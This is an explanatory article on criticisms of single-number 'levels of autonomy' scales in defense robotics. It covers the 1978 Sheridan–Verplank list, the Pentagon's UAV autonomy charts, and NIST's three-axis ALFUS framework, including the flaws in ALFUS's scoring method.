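# Critiques of one-dimensional levels of autonomy in defense and human-robot interaction

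## What levels of autonomy are and how defense programs came to use them

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that engineers and planners use to rank how much a machine does without a human. Such a scale runs from a person steering the machine by remote control to the machine working alone. Many drivers know the idea from the levels 0 to 5 that the engineering society SAE applies to automated cars. The US Department of Defense began using a scale of this kind to plan its drones around 2000.

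Anyone who uses such a ladder assumes that one number can describe how autonomous a machine is. From 2003 onward, critics inside and outside the US government disputed that assumption. Engineers working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated machines on three scales at once. A Pentagon advisory board told the Defense Department to drop levels, and a group of robotics researchers argued that the word "autonomy" covers at least two different properties. Much of the dispute traces back to a 1978 list of ten levels, which had a narrower purpose than the ladders defense planners later used.

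### Supervisory control and the ten levels of 1978

The list of levels comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person operates from a distance. Divers were then reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for one-off jobs on the seabed. The practical course was to add a modest amount of computing to the teleoperator and leave planning and the harder decisions to a person.

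Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. The machine has its own computer and can act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches from a distance and occasionally steps in to drive it directly or reprogram it. In the late 1970s, for example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had an experimental arm that could be programmed to take a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, set a grip force, recorded a half turn, and added a small outward pull. If the pull met resistance above a set threshold, the nut was still on its thread and the program repeated. Otherwise, the nut was free and control returned to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

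Such arrangements burden the supervisor. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described workplaces where automation had left operators with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

Human factors engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which functions of a task go to the human, which go to the machine, and which the two share. With the MIT arm, the person chooses the nut and the computer turns it. The ten levels provide terms for describing these decisions, and are paraphrased below.

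| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not perform it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves |
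| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the human should know |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if so, whether to report it |

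Different steps on the scale change different things. Over the first four levels the computer takes over more of the choosing, and at level 5 it takes over carrying out the choice. Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of the human not responding is reversed. If the link to the surface fails when the arm is about to cut a cable, the arm waits at level 5 but cuts at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the only change is that the human knows less about what the machine does. At level 10 the machine also acts on its own initiative.

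Each level also describes how a person and a computer handle one decision. Within a single job that takes minutes, the MIT arm is at or near level 1 when the operator picks the nut and around level 7 when the arm turns it. Giving the whole arm one level would require choosing which of its decisions counts, and the list has no rule for that choice.

### What an ordinal scale asserts

The ten numbers form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without specifying how far apart they are. Placing things on such a scale implies that any two can be compared, so that one ranks above the other or they rank equally, and that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Because the numbers give only the order, replacing every level x with f(x), where f is any strictly increasing function, would lose no information.

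This rules out most arithmetic, because averages, differences and rates of growth on an ordinal scale depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. For example, a squadron with vehicles at levels 2 and 8 has an average of 5, so it looks less autonomous than a squadron with vehicles at levels 5 and 6, which has an average of 5.5. Relabeling levels 8, 9 and 10 as 20, 21 and 22 keeps the order intact but raises the first squadron's average to 11, above the second's, although no vehicle has changed.

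A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better. Few operators would want level 10, at which the machine may act without telling anyone. The main assumption behind such a scale is that any two items on it can be ranked against each other, and researchers still dispute whether this is true of degrees of autonomy.

Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about how the list was received. A discussion of the levels and their critics on STS Roundtable quotes him as saying in 2000 that "surprisingly, the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected."

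### Four ratings in place of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with a separate level of automation for each of four stages of a task. The stages are roughly those by which a person handles information: acquiring it, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper sought an objective basis for deciding which functions engineers should automate and how far. It started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can burden the operator with new coordination work.

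The result is a profile, with one rating for each stage. A reconnaissance drone that films a valley and sorts the footage by itself but leaves every decision to an analyst would rate high on the first two stages and low on the last two. A mine-clearing arm that needs a person to find and identify the mine but selects and makes the cuts on its own would rate low on the first two and high on the last two. Which machine is more autonomous depends on the stage. Averaging the four ratings would not settle the question, because an average needs equal steps between levels and a weight for each stage, and an ordinal scale supplies neither. The best-known revision of the 1978 list, one of whose three authors had also co-written the original, had therefore given up the single number before most of the criticism began.

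STS Roundtable grants that the four stages are a refinement but holds that they still imply that full automation is the goal. This seems an unfair reading of the 2000 paper. Asking how far to automate a function makes sense only if the answer can be less than "completely", and the paper's concern about coordination gives a reason why it might be. STS Roundtable's second complaint, that one-dimensional levels can represent only cases in which more automation comes with less human control, is stronger. Splitting one such scale into four does not remove that trade-off. Each of the four still links more automation to less human control, so none can represent a design that gives both the machine and the person more to do.

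### The ladder in Pentagon planning

Military planners wanted a scale to show how the aircraft they were buying would improve. In 2000 a fixed-wing vehicle initiative in the Office of the Secretary of Defense called for a metric of autonomy, and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed ten Autonomous Control Levels in response. Bruce Clough of the laboratory described the levels in a 2002 paper. He distinguished an automatic system, which does exactly what its program prescribes, from an autonomous one, which has choices to make.

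The Department of Defense published a chart entitled "Autonomous Control Level Trend" in its *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) and again in its *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002). In the 2002 version, level 1 is a remotely guided aircraft. The aircraft diagnoses its own condition in real time at level 2, adapts to failures and flight conditions at level 3, and replans its route on board at level 4. Levels 5 through 10 are group coordination, group tactical replanning, group tactical goals, distributed control, group strategic goals and fully autonomous swarms. The horizontal axis runs from 1955 to 2025, and the chart shows the reconnaissance drones Pioneer, Predator and Global Hawk along with combat drones that were still in development.

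Whether or not its makers had the MIT list in mind, the Pentagon's chart has a similar form, with ten numbered levels that run from remote control to machines acting on their own. The 1978 MIT list ranks ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, but the chart's labels name things that aircraft can do, and none after the first mentions a person. From level 5 upward, the labels describe groups. Going by the labels alone, a single aircraft that could fly a whole mission without any human contact would stop at level 4, below a formation whose members coordinate under close human direction. The chart uses one scale for at least two questions, how much an aircraft can do unaided and how many aircraft act together.

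The word "trend" in its title raises a further difficulty. In the same chapter the planners plotted the speed of microprocessors, measured in hertz, and extrapolated it on the assumption that speed doubles every 18 months. Doubling has a meaning in hertz. It has none on an ordinal scale, where a climb from 2 to 4 is a change of rank and the slope of the line depends on how the draftsman spaced the labels. (Even the processor forecast failed. The department expected terahertz chips on the market between 2015 and 2020, and ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz.)

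One sentence in the 2002 roadmap suggests a different idea of a level. The Department of Defense expected that forces would probably need "scalable levels" of autonomous operation to suit rules of engagement that vary from peacekeeping to full combat. In that sense, a level is a setting that commanders raise or lower according to what they are willing to permit, whereas on the chart it is a capability that an aircraft reaches when the technology is ready. A drone that can replan its own route but is under orders not to has a different level in each sense, and the planners used the same vocabulary for both.

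### What program managers hoped to gain

Numbered levels of autonomy appeal to program managers because they seem to offer a shared way to describe capabilities that do not yet exist. The Department of Defense's first roadmap covered 25 years because the department estimated that it would take 15 years to bring a laboratory demonstration into the field and another 10 to develop the fielded system further. A manager who commits money now to an aircraft that will fly in 15 years needs the laboratory, the contractor and the officer who writes the requirement to have the same understanding of what it should be able to do. Managers can also attach a date to a level and use it as a milestone.

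The department intended all its trend forecasts to help managers check whether current programs were "underachieving or overreaching", find when a new capability would become feasible, and choose which research to support in the meantime. Once autonomy had a scale, it could be charted like engines, sensors and data links, and managers could compare vehicles with one another.

The Pentagon also linked higher autonomy levels to new missions. In *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, an article on a later roadmap, Gilmore quoted the Pentagon official Weatherington, who expected a rising autonomy level to "open the avenue for additional mission areas". According to the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005), the department's 2005 roadmap forecast that unmanned aircraft would carry out airlift, long-range strike and even air-to-air combat within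 about two decades.

Meanwhile the number of machines to plan for grew very fast. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the research organization CNA, put the department's stock of unmanned aircraft at 163 in 2003 and close to 11,000 in 2013. He also found that the shared language had not arrived. Technology experts, system developers and program managers still lacked common terms for autonomy, and he counted this among the major impediments to the development of autonomous weapons. A scale from 0 to 10 was by then easy to come by. What people lacked was agreement on what it measured, and by 2017 the critics had been pressing that point for more than a decade:

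- 2003–2008: Working groups that NIST sponsored develop ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which rates a system on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans.
- From 2010: Matthew Johnson and colleagues develop coactive design, a method that starts from the ways in which people and machines depend on one another. Johnson, in *Coactive Design*, a later set of slides, objects that function allocation reduces work to the decomposition of tasks.
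- July 2012: In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense calls studies of levels counter-productive, holds that their users had misread Sheridan, and proposes a framework to replace them.
- May/June 2013: Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods publish "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, in which they deny that autonomy is one-dimensional.

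## ALFUS, the NIST framework that rates autonomy on three axes

ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, began because the field lacked a shared vocabulary. NIST hosted the first workshop on July 18, 2003, where people from more than 20 military and civilian government organizations described the aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles they worked on and the measures they used. The group held 16 more workshops by the end of 2007. Its contributors included Bruce Clough, who had described the Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels. From 2004 the group also worked with Future Combat Systems, an Army program whose planned family of robots was then the Defense Department's largest.

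The participants had many scales to choose from, several of which Huang collected in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of NIST briefing slides. An officer who asked for "level 4" could have meant any of five things. At level 4 on Sheridan's list, the computer suggests one course of action. On a NASA scale for ranking options, level 4 means that the human and the computer both rank them and the computer's ranking takes precedence. The Army Science Board's level 4 is a semi-automated mission with simple decision-making, with a cruise missile as the example. On a scale for ground vehicles, a level 4 vehicle can recognize simple shapes and follow a soldier on a road march. The Air Force also has a ladder, on which a level 4 aircraft replans its own route.

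The group's early model already had more than one dimension. In *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2003) sorted levels into three tiers (a subsystem, a whole system, a system of systems) and divided each tier by task complexity, environmental complexity, human involvement and some quality factors. Task complexity, environmental complexity and human involvement later became the framework's three axes, and the tiers and quality factors became less central. The fullest account of the framework is the second volume of NIST Special Publication 1011, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, December 2007).

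### Why a washing machine is not highly autonomous

ALFUS defines an unmanned system as a powered physical system with no human operator aboard that acts on the physical world to carry out assigned tasks. The definition includes unattended ground sensors and munitions but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so the framework does not cover the Army Science Board's cruise missile.

ALFUS defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own integrated ability to sense, perceive, analyze, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach the goals assigned to it. The working group called these seven abilities the root autonomous capabilities. Even a fully autonomous machine under ALFUS does not choose its own mission, so the framework has no counterpart to level 10 of the 1978 list, where the computer decides whether to do the job at all.

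Huang and colleagues reject the conventional notion of autonomy, which they say covered only how little a person has to do. They point out that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, yet nobody considers it highly autonomous. In the briefing slides, Huang compared the washing machine with a scouting mission and described the contrast as one between operating without humans and performing like a human. A scale based only on human contact would rank the washing machine above a scout robot that contacts its operator twice an hour, even though the robot has to cope with terrain, weather and perhaps an enemy, while the washing machine runs a fixed program in a closed drum.

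ALFUS describes a machine by the missions it can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how much independence people can allow it. The group called this combination contextual autonomous capability. At the low end, a person remotely controls the machine in a simple task and environment. In the middle, the machine plans and carries out a mission that an operator has specified, but it has limited understanding of changes around it and relies on the operator for about half of the input. At the high end, it completes all its assigned missions, including the most complex ones, adapts to the broadest range of changes, and needs no operator intervention.

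The words "can be allowed" in the group's definition make it somewhat unclear whether the third item measures what the machine could safely be trusted with or what its commander permits. The Pentagon's 2002 roadmap has the same ambiguity. The metrics for human independence mostly record what happens during a mission, so the rating tends toward measuring what the commander permits.

### The renaming of "level of autonomy"

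At the first workshop, "level of autonomy" meant the rating on all three axes. The group later narrowed the phrase to mean human independence and gave the three-axis model a new name. The human axis had been "human-robot interaction", which falls as machines do more by themselves, so the group reversed it to make all three axes run in the same direction. The group also renamed "environmental difficulty" to "environmental complexity" because "difficulty" seemed too subjective.

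*Characterizing Unmanned System Autonomy* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2007), presented at a defense conference in Orlando that April, treated contextual autonomous capability and level of autonomy as two analyses and named both in its subtitle. The terminology volume of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) made the division explicit. It defines level of autonomy as a set of progressive indices for a system's capability to perform its missions independent of human interaction, and equates it with the human-independence axis. Mission and environment provide the context for interpreting that level.

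In the final vocabulary, the washing machine can have a high autonomy level, because it runs without people, and a low contextual autonomous capability, because its job and surroundings are simple. The 2007 volume still says next to the new definitions that the washing machine does not have a high autonomy level, which is true only in the older sense of the term. Huang and colleagues accept this consequence of the new definitions elsewhere, writing that an ant and a robot that both operate without human help might have the same level of autonomy in totally different contexts.

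The narrower meaning is at least clear, since an engineer can say what an autonomy level of 8 measures. But program managers already used "autonomy level" to mean a machine's overall ability, and anyone who saw an ALFUS autonomy level without the other two scores would probably read it that way.

### What evaluators measure on each axis

The simplest metric for **human independence** is the share of mission time during which people intervene, from near 0 to 100 percent. Another is how much of the mission plan people prepare in advance. Two more metrics are ranked lists. One ranks the level of authority at which the operator gives instructions, from direct control of the motors through autopilot settings, routes, mission tasks, tactical goals and strategic goals to the assignment of whole missions. The other ranks communication. At the bottom, the machine relies on people to decide what it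 should communicate. Further up, it asks for approval or starts a conversation with its operator, and at the top it identifies the right people and negotiates with them. Operator workload is also a metric, though the group had not settled what counts as low, medium or high.

Another candidate metric, which the working group called robotic independence, was the levels of human interaction with automation developed by Sheridan and his colleagues. In ALFUS, the 1978 ladder and its successors are thus one possible metric among several on one of three axes.

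The metrics can give conflicting results. A drone might fly for ten hours and need a person's approval only for its most important decision, a step that takes the person 12 minutes. People intervene during 2 percent of the mission, which suggests very high independence, but the drone cannot make that decision on its own. Which measure describes the drone better depends on what the commander wants to know.

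**Mission complexity.** The metrics fall into four groups. Tasking covers how many layers of subtasks the job has, how many functions and vehicles it involves, how many decisions the machine faces and how much those decisions depend on one another. A full military mission can break down into nine layers: division, brigade, battalion, company, platoon, vehicle, skills, primitive movements and actuators. Collaboration ranges from none, through exchanges among a vehicle's own subsystems, to cooperation on a whole mission with an understanding of its intent. Planning covers how much of the mission the machine can perform without a prepared plan and how its plans compare with an operator's. Situation awareness covers how far around itself and how far ahead in time the machine understands events.

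Team size alone does not determine how complex a mission is. Huang and colleagues note that a single vehicle can have a complex mission, such as negotiating busy traffic or identifying a particular person in a large city.

**Environmental complexity.** For this axis the group tried to find one general measure. Its "solution ratio" divides the number of choices open to the robot by the number that would serve its task:

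solution ratio = possible choices ÷ correct choices

When a robot is surrounded by flat, harmless fields, every heading is acceptable, so the ratio of possible headings to acceptable ones is 1. At a junction with eight possible headings, two of which lead to the robot's goal, the ratio is 4. If no possible heading is acceptable, the ratio is infinite. If the robot cannot move, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

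A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both have a solution ratio of 1, though the tunnel is much harder to drive through. The group therefore added a level of difficulty, which runs from open ground to a passage beyond the machine's physical capability. A bridge 5 percent wider than the vehicle, for example, is "highly restrictive". A bridge two meters wide is therefore highly restrictive for a vehicle 1.9 meters wide but comfortable for one half as wide, so this part of the score depends on both the machine and the place, whereas the solution ratio was meant to be independent of the system.

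The group kept an earlier catalog of conditions alongside the ratio: static terrain, moving obstacles, electromagnetic interference, mobility, maps and navigation aids, urban features, rural features, weather, and an operational category that includes enemy fire and decoys. Some entries had draft scales. The scale for obstacle density ran from fewer than 10 to 1,000 obstacles per square kilometer.

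### The reference scale from 0 to 10

The working group summarized the list of metrics for program managers in a table, which is paraphrased here. Each entry for levels 1 to 9 covers three levels.

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, planned entirely in real time; human-level performance | Smallest share of workable choices and least margin for error; most change, risk and uncertainty | Machine works on its own with almost no human interaction and negotiates with the right people |
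| 7–9 | Team missions; much real-time planning; strategic-level awareness | Small share of workable choices; highly dynamic and adversarial; high risk | Machine informs people, who set strategic goals; interaction takes 6–35% of the time |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle; limited real-time planning; tactical-level awareness | Medium share of workable choices; dynamic but simple; medium risk | People approve decisions and set tactical goals; interaction takes 36–65% of the time |
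| 1–3 | Subsystem tasks and skills; low-fidelity awareness of internal state | Large share of workable choices; static and simple; low risk | People decide and provide waypoints; interaction takes 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | Simplest, yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

(The environment column uses the solution ratio upside down, as correct choices over possible ones, so here a small figure means a hard environment.)

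The scale has eleven numbers, but the group described only five steps. The table doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 6, and the group left each program to define its own levels from the summaries, so two programs could both follow the table and still mean different things by a 5.

The human-independence column also links interaction time to decision authority, assuming that a person who approves every decision is busy for at least a third of the mission. The ten-hour drone is a counterexample, because its need for approval places it at 4 to 6 but its 2 percent of interaction time places it near 10.

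The group also explored a second method for this axis, based on who performs the seven root capabilities. At the lowest level, a person directly controls all of them from off board. Next, the human controls more of them than the machine does, then the two share the work about equally, then the machine controls more, and finally the machine performs them all. "About equally" might mean that the machine contributes between 45 and 55 percent, or another range the program chose. The group cautioned that a person can take part throughout an operation while the machine still performs the capabilities, so it wanted the level to depend on how much the machine does. In some cases this is a better guide than interaction time. If a supervisor watches a screen for the entire mission but never touches the controls, the mission might count as 100 percent interaction time under one method and as full autonomy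 under the other.

### From subtasks to axis scores

To evaluate a mission with ALFUS, the evaluator chooses the metrics that apply to it, gives each a weight, and breaks the mission into smaller and smaller subtasks until they are small enough to judge. The evaluator then scores the lowest subtasks on the chosen metrics, averages the metric scores for each subtask, and averages the subtask scores to rate the larger task above them. Repeating the last step up to the top gives the mission three scores, one per axis. When a machine is still a concept and nobody can list all its subtasks, the evaluator can score the first layer of the breakdown directly.

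Huang, Pavek and colleagues (2006), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a progress report, described a spreadsheet tool for this work. The 2007 volume illustrates the tool with a route reconnaissance. One part of the mission is to follow another unit tactically, and one subtask of that is to move to a standoff position, a place some distance from the objective. The evaluator gives the subtask 6 on one mission-complexity metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The published calculation is:

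(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 15.6 / 2 = 7.8

The divisor is the number of metrics, whereas a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights. Here that sum is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, which gives 15.6 / 2.2, or about 7.1. With that divisor, the subtask's score would round to 7 instead of 8.

Dividing by the number of metrics can produce a score outside the range of its inputs, so the slip matters more than the small gap suggests. A subtask with 8 on both metrics would score (8 + 9.6) / 2 = 8.8, and one with 10 on both would score 11 on a scale that stops at 10. The inflation can also compound across layers. In the example, the score is inflated by a factor of 1.1, so with similar weights at three successive layers, a true average of 7.1 would reach the top as about 9.4.

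Elsewhere in the volume, Huang and colleagues ask whether the weights should always add up to 1, which would remove the problem, but they leave the question open. In the meantime, they allow metrics only weights of 0 or 1 and subtasks only a weight of 1. Their own example breaks this rule with a weight of 1.2. An irrelevant metric, with a weight of 0, must also be left out of the count when averaging. If the metric that scored 8 had a weight of 0, dividing by 2 would turn the remaining 6 into a 3.

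A correct average can still hide a difficult subtask. Suppose tactical following has two subtasks, the standoff, which scores 7.8, and another that scores 5, while the rest of the reconnaissance scores 4. Tactical following then rates (7.8 + 5) / 2 = 6.4, and the mission rates (6.4 + 4) / 2 = 5.2. A machine bought to handle missions of complexity 5 or 6 might fail at the standoff position.

The working group knew of this difficulty and considered alternatives. In the slides, Huang compares two ways to combine metrics on the mission axis. Adding the scores and rescaling the sum to 10 is simple, but the result can hide a very poor score on one metric, such as the delay in the machine's responses. For example, scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 produce a 7. Taking the lowest score gives a 1, which offers more assurance but can overconstrain the design and raise its cost. A third proposal was to add the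 scores within each of four categories (observing, orienting, deciding and acting) and then take the lowest of the four totals. The 2007 volume gives an example where taking the lowest score is plainly right. A machine with poor perception cannot support complex tactical behavior, so a good score for tactics should not make up for a poor score for perception.

The averages that ALFUS produces are also rough indications at best, because its scales lack the equal steps that an average needs. Huang explains in the terminology volume that the levels are not linear and that the scales of the metrics need not be. He suggests that the low levels should be reasonably close together, because the technology for them exists, while significant leaps may separate the high levels.

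### Three machines with a total of 15

Huang and colleagues raise the possibility of adding a machine's three scores together. They give three profiles that a designer might choose among, each with a total of 15. In the order mission, environment and independence, the profiles are (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6).

According to the reference table, a machine with the profile (5, 5, 5) carries out single-vehicle tasks in surroundings that change but are fairly simple, and a person approves its decisions. The (2, 5, 8) machine works in the same kind of surroundings but performs only subsystem tasks, such as keeping a sensor pointed at a moving object, while a person sets broad goals. The (7, 2, 6) machine takes part in team missions that involve a good deal of real-time planning, in static, simple surroundings, and a person approves its decisions.

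These differences affect how many people a unit needs and where it can send the machine. Over a four-hour mission, the first and third machines, in the 36 to 65 percent band, each need about 86 to 156 minutes of an operator's time, while the second needs about 14 to 84 minutes. One operator might manage several machines of the second kind, but those machines could not perform the mission that the third kind was built for, and the third kind might not cope with the conditions that the other two can handle.

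Of any two machines in the group, each scores higher than the other on at least one axis, so the scores do not show which machine is the most capable. The machines look the same by total only because adding the scores counts a point on one axis the same as a point on any other. Ninety-one combinations of whole-number scores from 0 to 10 add up to 15. They include (10, 5, 0), a mission for teams of teams that people carry out by remote control, and (0, 5, 10), a yes-or-no task that a machine carries out alone.

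Reducing the three scores to a total can hide a machine's failure to meet a buyer's requirement. The working group proposed that a mission's risk rises with the gap between the capability it requires and what the machine has, and that this gap can lie on any of the three axes. Suppose a mission requires (5, 5, 5). The (7, 2, 6) and (2, 5, 8) machines both match the required total of 15, but the first falls three points short on environment and the second three points short on mission.

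Adding the scores also brings back the problem the three axes were meant to solve. If independence is judged by intervention time alone, a washing machine could score 10 on that axis and 0 on the other two, mission and environment, for a total of 10. A robot vehicle that scores 3 on every axis would total 9 and rank below the washing machine.

The group nevertheless sketched, in an appendix, a way to combine the three axes into one level. It converted the level on each axis, from 0 to 9, to a score from 0 to 3, then added the three scores to get an overall level from 0 to 9. Level 10 was kept separate as the ultimate goal. The method depended on the hypothesis that every step on every axis carries the same weight. All three profiles above come out at level 6, as 2 + 2 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and 3 + 1 + 2. So does 3 + 3 + 0, which could describe a machine that people steer remotely through a complex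 mission in a dangerous place.

The working group did not endorse any such total. Huang and colleagues report a general consensus that a single index for contextual autonomous capability is oversimplified, and they grayed it out in their diagram of the framework's layers. They left open whether a sum might help designers weigh trade-offs between the axes. That use would require knowing how much a point on each axis matters to the buyer, which would vary by mission.

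In the group's slides, Huang's sample requirements specification sets a separate level for mission, human interaction and environment, with details under each. The mission is mine clearance and reconnaissance with 90 percent success. The operator intervenes at a rate of 20 percent, has six months of training, works under medium pressure and runs one machine. The terrain is field and sparse forest with grass and gravel, and the radio link drops out for at most 20 seconds at a time.

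## Why the ALFUS scores were little used

The sample specification for a mine-clearing robot in the NIST slides is exact about everything except the levels, which Huang wrote as "level N" for mission, "level M" for human interaction and "level L" for environment. A program would replace the letters with numbers. The numbers that Huang and colleagues give in the 2007 volume, such as the 7.8 for the standoff position and the three profiles with a total of 15, are only illustrations and not ratings of real vehicles.

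ALFUS consists of a vocabulary and a scoring method. By 2007 the vocabulary had spread to several standards and guides, but the scoring method was little used. The problems that the working group itself listed as unsolved largely explain why.

### Where the vocabulary went

At the first workshop, NIST set the goal of a "government wide consistent approach", because the Air Force and the Army Science Board already had separate scales. By the end of 2007, Huang and colleagues could list several documents that had begun to adopt, cite or otherwise use the group's terminology. Two were ASTM International standards, E2521-07, on terms for urban search and rescue robots, and F2541-06. The list also included the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, which sets common messages for unmanned vehicles and their controllers, a January 2007 Pentagon safety guide for buyers of unmanned systems, and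 performance measures for a Department of Homeland Security rescue-robot program.

All of them had access to the 2004 edition of the glossary, which defined a level of autonomy as an index of a system's capability to perform "assigned autonomous missions" and did not mention human independence. The group replaced this with the narrower definition in 2008, so anyone who borrowed the term in 2006 or 2007 borrowed the earlier sense.

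People can also cite a glossary without rating anything. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) quotes a definition of remote control, in which an off-board operator controls a machine continuously while observing it directly. This is one of four ALFUS modes, along with teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous, which Huang and colleagues distinguish from autonomy levels. A writer who needs only the names of the modes does not need the three axes.

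Even the vocabulary fell short of the 2003 goal. The Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, reviewed the question for the Air Force. Its briefing, *Beyond Pixie Dust* by Penney, Olsen and Deptula, found no definition of autonomy that people across the Defense Department accepted and used consistently. Ilachinski had reached much the same conclusion in 2017.

The evidence shows that ALFUS scoring did not become common practice. In *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) wrote that researchers had proposed many ways to calculate a level of autonomy, but that the field had not validated and adopted any single one. Durst worked at the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, which could have put a working method to direct use. A year later, twelve years after the first ALFUS workshop, Husar and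 Stracener (2015) described the Defense Department's tools for assessing autonomy as inconsistent. Some office may still have scored a vehicle without publishing the result.

### Questions the working group left open

The best-documented explanation is that the method was unfinished. Huang and colleagues published it as an initial version after participants in the sixteenth workshop decided to release the results while work continued. They devoted a chapter largely to its unresolved issues, several of which would stop an evaluator almost immediately.

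One problem is how to put measurements on a common scale. The ALFUS group mentions scales from 0 to 10, scales with three words (low, medium, high) and scales with five (minimum, low, medium, high, advanced), and says the verbal ones may need numbers before anyone can compare results. If an evaluator spaces the words evenly from 0 to 10, "high" becomes 10 on the three-word scale but 7.5 on the five-word scale, so two evaluators who agree about a robot could give it different scores.

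The problem goes deeper with operator workload, because the group had not settled what to count. It suggested the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or keystrokes a task takes, and the share of time the operator can look away from the screens. These measures can conflict. An operator who watches a single video feed without a break, in case a pedestrian steps in front of the robot, may press no keys at all. The workload is light by the first two measures but as heavy as it can be by the third, because the operator can never look away.

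The ALFUS group considered several ways to weight tasks, including on-off weights, linear or logarithmic scales, and an algorithm that would change the weights as conditions changed. In the meantime, it weighted every task equally. Huang and colleagues knew the drawback, noting that some tasks are critical to a mission while others only share information. With equal weights, a mission in which a robot crosses a minefield (scored 9) and then transmits a routine report (scored 1) gets a 5.

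The mission and environment axes overlap because every mission takes place in an environment, so it's often unclear which axis a difficulty belongs to. In a search of a collapsed building, for example, the victim is both the object of the mission and part of the environment. The ALFUS group wanted guidelines for such cases but had none, so one evaluator may count the same rubble on both axes and another on only one. The group considered merging the two axes but decided that keeping all three gave a better picture.

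The participants also disagreed about whether a mission's complexity depends on who performs it. Some argued that people and machines break a job into different tasks, so the mission score would change with the human's share of the work. Others held that a mission demands the same things whoever carries it out. This disagreement affects the trade-offs the group hoped designers would make. To judge the value of one more point of human independence, a designer has to hold the mission score constant, which may be impossible if the first view is right.

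ALFUS had no separate score for hardware. A faster processor, a camera with a wider view or a longer arm can let a robot handle harder missions, but such improvements would show up, if at all, in the mission and environment scores. A higher mission score could therefore mean that a robot planned better or that it had a longer arm. The ALFUS group considered a fourth axis for the "performer", which might cover how many missions a machine can handle and what it costs to switch between them, and thought that this might require a whole new set of metrics.

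ALFUS levels normally describe a task or machine as a whole, but a machine's actual level can change during a mission. For example, a supply truck might drive itself for 50 minutes, while a soldier steers it by remote control through a village for another 10. People intervene for about 17 percent of that mission, which the reference table places at levels 7 to 9 for human independence, but in the village the truck is at level 0. A commander deciding how many operators to send needs to know the level in the village as much as the overall level, and the group had not decided how ALFUS should treat the difference.

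Work on the spreadsheet for calculating scores stalled over these questions. According to NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (2004), the lead contractor of Future Combat Systems presented the tool that October, and the group planned to show a second version in late January 2005. By December 2007, Huang and colleagues were no longer concentrating on the tool, and said they could easily update it once the group agreed on the metrics. Waiting for agreement was understandable but may have been a mistake. Scoring a few real robots, even badly, would have shown which disagreements changed the results, which seventeen workshops had not settled by discussion.

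### The labor of scoring and the trouble with comparing

Even with settled metrics, the scoring would have taken a lot of work. The 2007 volume lists 17 metrics or groups of metrics, nine for the mission, five for human independence and three for the environment, besides the candidates still under study. If a mission in one environment has five tasks with five skills each, the evaluator has 25 skills to score and up to 425 judgments to make. A vehicle with ten such missions and four kinds of terrain would need up to 17,000 judgments.

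The ALFUS working group anticipated how much work scoring could take. Huang and colleagues asked whether a machine's overall level should be a weighted average over all its missions. If that required breaking down every mission in every environment, they wrote, it would take "an enormous amount of effort". Their shortcut of scoring only the first layer was meant for machines still at the concept stage.

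The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the mission into subtasks. Suppose one evaluator lists a hard subtask that scores 8 and an easy one that scores 4, for an average of 6. If a second evaluator lists the easy part as three subtasks at the same layer, each scoring 4, the average falls to (8 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 5, although the robot and the mission are the same.

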